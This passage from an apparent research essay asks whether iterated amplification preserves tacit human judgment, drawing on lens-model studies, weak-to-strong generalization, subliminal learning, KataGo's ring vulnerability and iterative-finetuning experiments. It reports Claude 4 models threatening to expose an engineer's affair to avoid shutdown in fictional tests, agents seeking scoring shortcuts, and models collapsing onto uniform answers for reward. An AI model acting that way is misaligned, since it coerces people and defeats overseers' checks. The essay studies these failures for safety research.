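- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if she gives the cues roughly the right weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is high if she is more optimistic than her own formula about the applicants who turn out better than the cues suggested.

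Replacing her with her formula makes Rₛ equal to 1, because the formula always gives the same judgment for the same inputs. The square root then becomes zero, which removes the C term and leaves only G · Rₑ. The formula is therefore more consistent than she is, but it loses whatever C measured.

The tacit skill is in C. The loan officer may notice that an applicant avoids a question about a previous business, a cue that isn't on the researchers' list. Or she may combine cues in a way that no weighted sum can express, as the bakery's lawyer did when she found two terms acceptable separately but unfair together.

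Across all the tasks C averaged only 0.05, so there was usually little to lose. It was higher for experts than for novices, and higher when judges had to work out the cues for themselves (0.13) than when researchers supplied them (0.03). Putting the average values for novices and experts into the equation gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, G | 0.83 | 0.68 |
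| Predictability, Rₑ | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Consistency, Rₛ | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Leftover skill, C | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Judge's accuracy, from the equation | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Formula's accuracy, G · Rₑ | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The experts were less accurate than the novices, but this doesn't show that expertise hurts, because their tasks were less predictable and Karelaia and Hogarth found no significant difference in achievement. The relevant measure here is how far judges fall short of the formula, which is 0.13 for novices and only 0.02 for experts. The experts would have matched the formula if their C had been 0.23 instead of 0.17.

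These figures probably apply more to simple tasks than to leases. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, usually with two or three cues, and when a laboratory paper gave no value for C, Karelaia and Hogarth took it to be zero. That assumption is reasonable for artificial data but leaves little room for tacit skill to appear. Karelaia and Hogarth also caution that only a test on new cases can establish how accurate a formula is.

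This research also can't reveal a constant bias, because it relies on correlations, which don't change when you add the same amount to every rating. In the fairness example, the student's ratings correlate perfectly with the truth even though every one is 0.5 too high. The lens model can still detect bad weights, which lower G for both the judge and her formula.

### What a network keeps that a formula drops

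A large neural network can learn more than weighted sums. It can learn that an unrestricted price rise is worse when leaving is expensive, and it can use any wording in the clause, including wording no researcher thought to list. So it could preserve much of the skill in C, as long as the evidence she used is in the text. An applicant's evasiveness in an interview would still be lost if the network received only the application form.

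The same flexibility lets a network copy habits that a formula would discard. Someone's judgments can depart from her formula because she is erratic or because she follows a more complicated pattern. The formula discards both kinds of departure, while the network discards only the erratic kind and learns the pattern, whether it is insight or superstition. If the loan officer distrusts applicants who have both a new job and a foreign surname, a network that reads the whole application can learn that distrust, but a formula based on income and debts can't express it.

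So a network should beat a simple formula when the expert's unexplained judgments mostly reflect skill, and may well do worse when they don't. Kaufmann and Wittmann tested only linear formulas, so we can't tell from their results how often each happens.

### Strong students, weak teachers

In the lens studies the student is much simpler than its teacher, whereas iterated amplification is supposed to produce a model more capable than the people supervising it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed a way to study this in advance. A small language model stands in for the human, and a larger one trains on its labels, mistakes included. In their experiments, the larger model usually outperformed its teacher.

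Researchers measure the improvement as the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" and "teacher" mean each model's accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60 per cent, the student's is 65 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the PGR is 0.25.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported much better student performance in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The main task was to say which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

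Several of the agents' methods work by treating the teacher with suspicion:

- One trains first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, and only afterwards on the rest, in smaller steps (PGR 0.68).
- Another keeps only the half of the examples whose labels fit best with the way the student's own network already groups them (0.75).
- A third estimates where the teacher tends to go wrong and corrects the labels accordingly (0.78).
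- The best of those they describe searches the student's network for something resembling a direction for truth, then favours examples where this agrees with the teacher (0.93).

All of these methods, except the one that uses the teacher's confidence, rely on the student already favoring some answers over others. A pretrained model's training data includes a great deal about what makes a reply good. Weak labels may mainly identify which question the student should answer. If so, even the teacher's systematic mistakes needn't do much harm. A PGR of 0.97 is hard to explain otherwise, since a teacher that small surely made some mistakes consistently.

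That is encouraging for preservation, but the experiment was easier than the lawyer's case. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score based on the correct labels, whereas nobody has a scorer like this for whether a clause is fair. The students never trained on those labels, but the agents used the scores to decide which methods to keep. The agents also looked for shortcuts. On a mathematics task, for example, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one.

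In a dataset of chat preferences, the "correct" label records which reply someone judged to be better. A student that recovers 97 per cent of the gap has avoided nearly all of the small model's mistakes, but any bias in those preferences is still scored as correct.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the student's own first guesses were poor. When Wen and colleagues tried the error-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences too crudely and that a better way of asking might have helped.

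Theoretical results are similar. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on a strong student's error, and finds that the student is limited mainly by the teacher's quality and the training objective. The teacher also needs to be well calibrated: when it is 70 per cent confident, for example, it should be right about 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise the student may inherit misplaced confidence as well as wrong answers.

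The same paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. For example, the judge of fairness has a mean squared error of 1.25 and her student has 0.25, and the difference of 1 equals the mean squared disagreement between them. Without those assumptions, disagreement need not mean improvement, since a student that answered at random would also disagree with her.

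### Which mistakes get through

Whether a student copies a mistake depends largely on whether it can predict the mistake from its inputs. Suppose the lawyer takes a full point off every score on Fridays. If a fifth of her ratings come from Fridays and the student's inputs don't include dates, it will score every clause 0.2 points too low. If they do include dates, it will learn to take off the full point only on Fridays.

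Mistakes that depend on the clause are easier to copy and more worrying. Say the lawyer reads a thousand clauses, a hundred of them printed in capitals. She has come to dislike capitals and calls all hundred unfair, although only fifty are. She also makes ninety random mistakes among the other nine hundred, so she is right 86 per cent of the time. A student that learns her usual verdict on each kind of clause loses the ninety random mistakes but keeps the fifty about capitals, which makes it right 95 per cent of the time. Anyone comparing the two accuracy figures would prefer the student, and would probably not notice that all its mistakes are of one kind.

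Random mistakes can also become systematic. Imagine a type of franchise clause that is always unfair but that the lawyer finds confusing, so she calls it fair 60 per cent of the time. A student that gives her most common verdict will call it fair every time, and her 60 per cent error rate becomes 100 per cent. Training on verdicts removes inconsistency by siding with the majority, which helps only on questions where the majority is right. (A student that reports probabilities would at least show some doubt here, if anyone looks at them.)

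A student trained for too long copies errors it could have avoided. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns that too much training makes a strong student overfit its teacher's labels. At first the student learns the broad pattern, where truth and labels mostly agree. If training continues, a large enough student can also fit the individual verdicts, including the ones the lawyer got wrong because she was tired.

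The error-correcting method from Wen and colleagues' experiment is the most direct attempt to stop systematic mistakes. It combines the student's own view with an estimate of how reliable the teacher is on cases like this one. Suppose the student thinks a clause has a 20 per cent chance of being unfair, and the lawyer then calls it unfair. On ordinary clauses she is right nine times out of ten, so the chance rises to

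(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69 per cent

If the clause is in capitals, she would have called it unfair whether or not it was, so her verdict adds no information and the chance stays at 20 per cent.

This works well if the method already accounts for her dislike of capitals. But it has no true answers to learn from, so it has to estimate her error rates by comparing her verdicts with the student's own guesses. If the student learned about contracts from documents by lawyers who also disliked capitals, its guesses will agree with her verdicts, and the method will treat that agreement as evidence that she is right. It can therefore remove the teacher's mistakes only when the student doesn't share them.

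### Traits that travel in unrelated data

All of these mistakes are visible in the labels. Someone who read enough of the lawyer's verdicts could discover that she dislikes capitals. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect called subliminal learning, in which a student model can pick up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to that trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure and tests its limits. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a copy of the original model, which has never seen the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy names cats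 more often than it did before training.

The trait seems to pass through only a few numbers in each list. Nief and colleagues cite research by Schrodi and others, who found that these are the places where teacher and student would have produced different digits. When the researchers hid those digits from the student during training, the effect disappeared. Zur and others offer a related explanation, that a network can't make one word or number more likely without also changing the odds of some unrelated ones. On this account, a student that learns to match the teacher's slightly unusual numbers also changes how likely it is to mention cats.

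As the title of their paper suggests, Nief and colleagues think the effect depends on a shortcut in training called LoRA. Instead of adjusting every number in a network's large tables of weights, LoRA freezes them and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

W₀ is the original table, B and A are two narrow tables that multiply together to give the correction, r is their width (the "rank"), and α sets the size of the correction. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full training adjusts 16 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 adjusts only 64,000. With so few numbers to adjust, the student may have to match the teacher's digits through a change that also shifts its preferences.

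The results fit this idea quite well. In one experiment the trait was a love of wolves. The model named wolves in 8.9 per cent of replies before training. After training, it named them in 1 per cent at rank 2, about 50 per cent at rank 32 and about 10 per cent at rank 512. Training the whole network removed the effect across the animals tested. The effect also failed to appear for some animals, such as dolphins, and in one model family, Llama 3.1.

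A student usually shows a trait passed on in training only when its prompt is similar to the one it was trained with. Nief and colleagues trained a student with a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT, and under that prompt it named wolves in 97.9 per cent of replies. Under a prompt identifying it as Qwen, the same student named them in 0.9 per cent. A developer who tested it only under the Qwen prompt would have concluded that nothing had been passed on.

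Subliminal learning therefore seems a fragile way to pass on a trait, and a weaker threat than the first reports suggested. This conclusion isn't settled, because Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether the LoRA explanation covers those cases.

Iterated amplification would meet some of the conditions. Each model learns from a team that includes its predecessor, and developers might well use the same prompt throughout. They could avoid the remaining conditions by training the whole network, which is more expensive. The lawyer's quirks are unlikely to spread this way, since she shares no weights with the student. But when a model writes the training answers in her place, as H′ did in the 2018 experiment, its quirks could in principle reach the student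 through answers that look normal to her.

### Does trained judgment carry over to new situations?

A student that copies the lawyer well on equipment leases still has to handle contracts unlike any it trained on. The best recent evidence on this comes from Anthropic's attempts to teach its Claude models good conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model works through a company's emails, which show that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

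Nearly all of Claude's training in harmless behaviour consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model could only reply. This worked for chats but carried over poorly to situations where the model could send emails and use other tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in those situations the model fell back on what it had learned from pretraining text, including stories about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if part of its training applied only to a character named Claude.

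The researchers first tried training on the right verdicts. They generated thousands of scenarios like those in the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the transcripts in which the model refused to do anything unethical. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent, even though every example showed a refusal in a very similar situation. Selecting the transcripts with a preference model, a network trained to predict which replies people would prefer, did even worse. The researchers believe the preference model, like the model it was judging, lacked a good idea of what proper conduct looked like in such a setting.

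The researchers then changed the examples so that the model talked about its ethics and values as it refused, and the misconduct rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice, did at least as well, although it contained nothing like the tests. But when the researchers left out the last step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19 per cent.

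Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that judgments carry over to new cases partly through the reasoning behind them, which is missing from X's training data if X trains only on the lawyer's verdicts. X might handle franchise contracts better if it trained on "unfair, because the bakery can't afford to leave when the price goes up" than on "unfair" alone.

But the reasons in their experiment came from a document that people had already written. For a tacit judgment, there may be no reasons to include. If developers insist on reasons, the lawyer will probably supply some, but they may be wrong, like a cyclist's explanation of how she keeps her balance. A student trained on the lawyer's verdicts and mistaken explanations could follow the explanations in new cases where they conflict with her judgment. Developers would first have to identify the cues she actually uses, as researchers did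 with the neonatal nurses, and check that those cues predict outcomes.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that good test results can be misleading if the training resembles the test. Training on scenarios like those in the tests reduced misconduct in the tests but not in separate automated audits. They consider such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it. Developers who kept correcting X on equipment leases until it agreed with the lawyer could accidentally do the same.

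Other results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train out ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. However, all ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure whether a change had helped. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, and distinguish them from tasks where researchers would have to rely on flawed human judgment to measure progress.

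Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He wrote this in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so the better methods had evidently not solved the problem. His team now wants to use what it can see inside a network to predict how training will affect a model's behavior.

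Even a sensible test may produce rates that don't hold in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in production. Models that tended to second-guess what a test was for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production. If the same holds for legal judgment, the bakery's lawyer could use a test to choose between two versions of X, but she couldn't rely on it to estimate how often the chosen version would be wrong about a franchise contract.

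## What happens to an unchecked error over many rounds of training?

A mistake about one franchise contract does little harm if a person reads X's answer and nothing else depends on it. But in iterated amplification, X then answers subquestions for the team that trains the next model, so its mistake becomes part of that model's training. The guess that the exit fee was "heavy but bearable" might disappear after a few rounds, or it might remain after twenty, with other mistakes built on it.

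### Three illustrations

These calculations use invented numbers, and each depends on assumptions that real training may not meet.

Voting is the obvious way to get rid of mistakes. Suppose eleven answerers each get 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least six of them are right is

Σ C(11, k) · 0.8ᵏ · 0.2¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 98.8 per cent

where k runs from 6 to 11. But now suppose they share half of their mistakes, so that on 10 per cent of questions all eleven give the same wrong answer. Each of them is still right 80 per cent of the time. Yet the majority can't be right more than 90 per cent of the time, whether there are eleven answerers or eleven thousand. Copies of one model probably share a lot of their mistakes.

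Small error rates matter more in long chains of reasoning. Suppose an answer needs 50 intuitive steps, each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and any wrong step spoils the answer. The answer is then right with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. Having eleven copies vote on every step would make the answer right practically every time if the copies' mistakes were independent, but would leave the figure at 60 per cent if they all made the same mistakes.

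The last calculation follows mistakes from round to round. Let S be the share of a model's intuitions that are wrong. Each round adds a further share a, and checks then remove a fraction c of all the wrong intuitions present:

new S = (1 − c)(S + a)

S stops changing when it reaches a(1 − c)/c. If a is 1 per cent, S settles at 1 per cent when the checks catch half of the wrong intuitions each round, and at 9 per cent when they catch a tenth.

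This assumes that the checks find every kind of mistake equally easily. If they instead catch half of most kinds but never catch one kind, which makes up a tenth of new mistakes, the ordinary mistakes level off at 0.9 per cent while the uncatchable ones grow by 0.1 percentage points every round. The uncatchable ones make up half of all mistakes after nine rounds and more than three-quarters after thirty. A developer who judged the checks by how many mistakes they caught could easily miss this.

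The calculation also assumes that mistakes don't breed. If the team relies on each wrong intuition and so picks up b new ones per round, every round multiplies the existing stock by

(1 − c)(1 + b)

Old mistakes fade if the multiplier per round is below 1, persist if it is exactly 1, and grow if it is above 1. When checks catch only a tenth of mistakes, b needs to be just over 11 per cent for mistakes to grow. Nobody has measured b or c for iterated amplification, but experiments on related kinds of training give some idea of what makes each large or small.

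### The encircling groups in Go

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, made one kind of mistake through years of training. It trains much as AlphaGo Zero did, by playing itself and learning to predict both its own search's choices and the eventual winner. In Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator explained that the network learns from a stronger player, which is a search built on the network itself. The search has the role of amplification, and training the network on its results is distillation.

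In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It first won by making KataGo pass too early, which the researchers blocked with a simple rule. When they repeated the training against the corrected KataGo, the attacker found a much deeper weakness.

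The attacker makes a small group inside KataGo's territory and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring and starts to fill its liberties. KataGo could usually still save the ring, but it plays elsewhere. In most of these games, it estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until very late, often until one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues measured KataGo's search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines for each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker beat it in 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The attacker used only 600 visits and was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur,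 learned the attacker's strategy from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help.

Searching more helped, but surprisingly little. The search is partly independent of the network because the rules of Go determine when stones are captured. If the search looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, it reveals that the ring was in danger. Before that point, it relies on the network to select moves and evaluate the resulting positions, and the network keeps rating the ring as safe. Checking thousands of similar positions with the same network therefore does little to correct the error.

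It is harder to see why training didn't correct the mistake, since every self-play game had a real winner. Wu suggested an explanation in a 2023 comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer about the attack. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly passed information between neighbouring points. A natural way for such a network to count liberties is to add them from stone to stone along a group. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the count can go round and include the same liberties again. A group with six liberties might then register as having twelve and appear to be winning a race it is about to lose.

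Wu was a little over 70 per cent confident that this was broadly right. He had found that the misjudgment disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the inner group remained surrounded. He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. A counting method that fails only on these rings is therefore rarely wrong, and training does little to replace it with a more complicated one.

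Self-play probably made this worse. Both players use the same network, which rates rings as safe, so neither is likely to attack one. The games then include few captured rings, and the network keeps rating rings as safe. In terms of the earlier calculation, checking against the true winner gives a high c for mistakes that decide ordinary games, but c was close to zero for this mistake.

Other programs had the same weakness. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. These win rates are low, but a program that loses to amateurs shouldn't win any of these games. People have since beaten those two programs and several others with the same trick. If developers had used a vote among all these programs to judge whether a ring was safe, nearly all of them could have been wrong.

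### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions with a ring already on the board, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against a repaired network from May 2023, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

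In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and tried two others. The table gives the results for attackers that the two teams trained against each network.

| Network under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same network | 10,000,000 | 72% |
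| KataGo in May 2023, after training on some ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, after more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, after more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program built on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't form a neat trend, because the researchers put different amounts of effort into training each attacker. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research team's plain-language account of the work.

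In the nine-round repair, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and the attacker to beat KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, the repaired networks beat nearly all the attackers they had already faced, but they did much worse against new ones. A new attacker that had not trained against any of the intermediate networks won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, using less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the network it beat. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the repair had helped somewhat.

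The new attackers generally used a ring of a different size, or a different shape inside it. A person would hardly notice these differences and could defend against all the attacks in much the same way, but each variation was almost a new problem for the networks. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that didn't involve rings. In it, KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

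Tseng and colleagues trained the first transformer-based Go program of professional strength, and it still lost to the ring attack. Every layer of a transformer can combine information from the entire board, so the loss suggests that convolution isn't the whole problem. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the likely causes were self-play or something more general about deep learning. The result weakens Wu's point about how the network counts more than his point about rare positions.

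A hybrid network did somewhat better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolution with a transformer, and reduced the attack's success rate from about 70 to 24 per cent. That test used only 24 games, with ring patterns supplied by Wang and colleagues, so it doesn't show how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

In the March 2026 interview, Wu told Go Magic that, thanks to the extra examples, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He also said that nobody knows how to make a network reliable on such positions, because there are too many combinations of rings, eyes and liberties to cover by hand. That August, KataGo's training site announced that self-play was switching to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than the old ones. Its announcements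 don't mention rings, and the 2024 result is a reason not to assume that the switch has fixed the errors.

Iterated amplification has one advantage over KataGo because a person takes part in every round. People usually understand the danger to a ring once someone has explained it, so a human overseer could have corrected the network early on, but only if she looked at the board. In the second round, the bakery's lawyer sees the word "unfair" and doesn't reread the clause, so she relies on X's judgment much as the search relies on the network's.

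### Taking the most common answer as the truth

A game of Go has a winner, so training can be checked against the result. For questions with no known answer, developers can have a model answer each question several times and train it towards the most common answer. When that answer is wrong, this training can turn a moderate tendency to give it into a near certainty.

To illustrate this, take 100 yes-or-no questions. On 70 of them the model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, and on the other 30 it gives the right answer only 40 per cent of the time. In each round it answers every question eleven times and learns to give each answer as often as such a vote would choose it. (This assumes that what it learns about one question doesn't affect the others.)

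| | Right on the 70 questions | Right on the 30 questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| After one round | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| After two rounds | 97% | 3% | 69% |

Average accuracy rises in both rounds, so a developer who watched only the average would see only improvement. But on thirty questions, the model now gives the same wrong answer almost every time. Before training, its answers to these questions varied, and anyone who asked one of them a few times would have seen that sign of doubt. Training removed the sign by making the answers consistent.

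In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of training on mathematics problems. At first their models improved about as much as models trained on the correct answers, but performance collapsed when training went on for long enough. The models had learned to give the same final answer to every question, which produces perfect agreement and therefore a perfect reward.

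*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes another system that writes its own questions. One copy of a model writes problems meant to be difficult for a second copy, which trains on its own majority answers. The share of these answers that were correct fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. The model's scores on standard mathematics tests still improved over the same rounds, so training on answers that are often wrong can be useful for a while. The answers became less accurate partly because the questions got harder. That is a bad sign for iterated amplification, which is also supposed to move on to harder questions as the model improves.

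### Checkers that are wrong themselves

An outside checker can prevent a collapse like this even if it makes mistakes, because a model can't pass its checks just by giving consistent answers. Over many rounds, though, the checker's own mistakes come to limit how accurate the model can get.

The judge from the earlier example scores every clause 0.5 too generously. If a model's scores start out 1.0 too generous, and each round of selection and retraining moves them halfway towards hers, the model's bias falls to 0.75, then 0.625, and settles at 0.5. Under the same judge, a better model with a bias of 0.2 would get worse, rising to 0.35, then 0.425, and also settling at 0.5. Checking helps only as long as the model is worse than its checker, and iterated amplification is supposed to produce models that no longer are.

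Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for linear regression in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. They filtered each round of synthetic data through an outside verifier. Retraining could improve the model in the short run, but in the long run it pulled the model's estimates towards the verifier's own. Large language models are much more complicated, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. Still, the result fits *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, where planning improved markedly when the selection kept only valid plans, since a checker that tests validity has almost no bias to pass on.

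The amplified team could in principle check better each round, because the lawyer has a stronger model to help her. Whether it does depends on how often that model makes mistakes that she would also miss. If the judge's assistants have all learned to be as generous as she is, the team's bias will stay at 0.5 however many of them she consults.

### What happens to a trait after many generations

The examples so far concern right and wrong answers, but Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied attitudes and habits in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They gave language models one of seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA. They then trained a series of models, each on text the previous model had written. Another language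 model scored each generation's replies from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth round or later.

In one set of experiments, each generation of a model learned to imitate the previous generation's replies to people asking for advice. Every round started from the same original model, so a trait could pass to the next generation only through the text of those replies. The trait usually stayed about as strong or faded. With large enough training sets, a mystical, effusive style that the researchers called "bliss" lasted at least twenty rounds without getting stronger.

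Roe and colleagues found that errors grew in some cases, but this growth was fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when they used 24 examples to create the first model and 30 or 40 in each later round. With 26 examples at the start, it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round. When they repeated some of the cases that had shown growth, changing only the random choices in later rounds, flattery grew again in five out of ten attempts and superstitious optimism in none. When they retrained the first model as well, the growth never came back.

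The results were similar when the models wrote free-form documents, which is closer to how a future model might learn from AI-written web pages. Traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Here and in the imitation experiments, growth usually came with a loss of coherence. One model reached nearly the maximum score for superstitious optimism by replying mostly with strings of lucky emojis.

Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. In each round, the preferred replies came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, which didn't have the trait. This setup was meant to imitate a company whose users keep preferring its newest model. Each round also continued from the latest model's weights instead of starting afresh. Under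 these conditions, traits grew over a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The replies often remained fairly coherent, though their sentences became much shorter.

The trait was the main consistent difference between the preferred and rejected replies, so every round rewarded more of it. DPO penalizes moving too far from a reference model, but here the reference was the model at the start of that round. Ten small steps in the same direction could therefore add up to a large change without a large penalty in any round.

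When Roe and colleagues restarted each round from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. In the one combination of settings where a trait still grew, the growth stopped after the second round. They suggest that companies limit how many rounds of preference training they stack, and watch for traits that human raters tend to reward, such as exaggerated positivity.

These experiments were small, with single-turn prompts, two families of models, and only twelve test questions per trait. The preference experiment also assumed that the newest model would always win, whereas real users might get tired of it. Most of the seven traits are quite unlike a lawyer's mistake about exit fees, because they were foreign to the original model, so restarting from that model pulled each new generation back towards normal. If the original model already leaned towards "heavy but bearable", because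 it had read thousands of documents that make light of exit fees, a restart would probably bring the mistake back instead of removing it.

### Model collapse, and what fades with the errors

Earlier research had suggested that training on a model's own output was much more dangerous. Shumailov and others reported in 2024 that models lose quality and diversity when they train repeatedly on text from their predecessors, an effect known as model collapse. Roe and colleagues also cite Ren and others, who proved that repeated training must amplify a model's initial biases under an idealised model of learning, and confirmed this in an experiment on reply length. They also cite Wang and others (not the team that attacked KataGo), who found that a political slant grew as GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on its own political articles.

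These findings conflict less than they seem. Ren's experiment used DPO, the method that also produced growth for Roe and colleagues. The GPT-2 result is harder to reconcile, though the model was much smaller and older. Research on model collapse measures general quality, which can fall while a particular trait also fades. Roe and colleagues describe collapse as a partial shield, since a model usually stops making sense before a trait becomes extreme.

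Collapse is itself a problem for preserving intuition. Suppose the lawyer recognises a rare kind of seasonal business for which an ordinary exit fee is ruinous, and this affects one verdict in a thousand. Each new model trains on 1,000 verdicts from the previous one and reproduces the frequencies it finds. The first batch has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of the exception, in which case no later model can learn it from the data. By the fifth round, the chance that the exception has disappeared is about 73 per cent. The process doesn't distinguish rare insights from rare mistakes, so repeated imitation can remove both.

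Using larger training sets or keeping some of the original data would make this less likely. Gerstgrasser and others and Dohmatob and others showed in 2024 that mixing real data with machine-made data can prevent model collapse. Developers could similarly include the lawyer's own verdicts in every round, but this would also reintroduce any bias in those verdicts each time.

### When errors fade, persist or grow

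An unchecked error is most likely to fade if it is random, or if the model that each round starts from doesn't tend to make it. Copies that make independent mistakes can outvote the error, and repeated imitation tends to lose it. Checks make it fade faster as long as they don't depend on the intuition they are checking.

Errors persist when every copy shares them and nothing in training tests them. KataGo's mistake lasted through millions of games with reliable results because so few of them were decided by a ring of stones. Many of a lawyer's intuitions could be like this, sound on common clauses but wrong on a rare combination.

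An error grows only if something reinforces it every round. Majority voting does this whenever most copies are wrong, and preference training does it whenever raters like the results of the error. An error can also spread without getting stronger, because later judgments depend on it. If the lawyer wrongly thinks exit fees are bearable, X may later recommend larger loans to the businesses that owe them.

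The results from Roe and colleagues are fairly reassuring about the early imitation stage of Christiano's plan. They are more worrying about the reward training that follows, where an overseer who consistently likes a certain sort of answer could reinforce it round after round. Developers could restart each round from the original model, as Roe and colleagues did, though this would mean repeating a lot of training. Restarting would undo earlier rounds' changes to the weights, but the new model would still have to learn from the team's latest answers. The team would have produced those answers with help from the previous X, which rates the exit fee as bearable.

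## Can anyone still tell which answers rested on intuition alone?

If the bakery signs the lease and then can't pay the exit fee, someone will want to know why X rated it as bearable. The reason is easy to find in the first round, before any training. Suppose the developers had asked everyone in the process to flag their guesses. The record of one consultation might look like this:

- Is the clause fair? Unfair.
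  - What can the supplier do under it? Raise the charge by any amount on thirty days' notice.
  - What would leaving cost? Six months' charges.
  - Are such terms common in equipment leases? Yes, both are.
  - Could a firm of this size bear the exit fee? It would be heavy but bearable.
    - How much cash does such a firm keep? Probably enough, but I am guessing.

Anyone can follow this tree from the verdict down to the guess in under a minute. But X trains only on the clause and the word "unfair", not on the rest of the tree.

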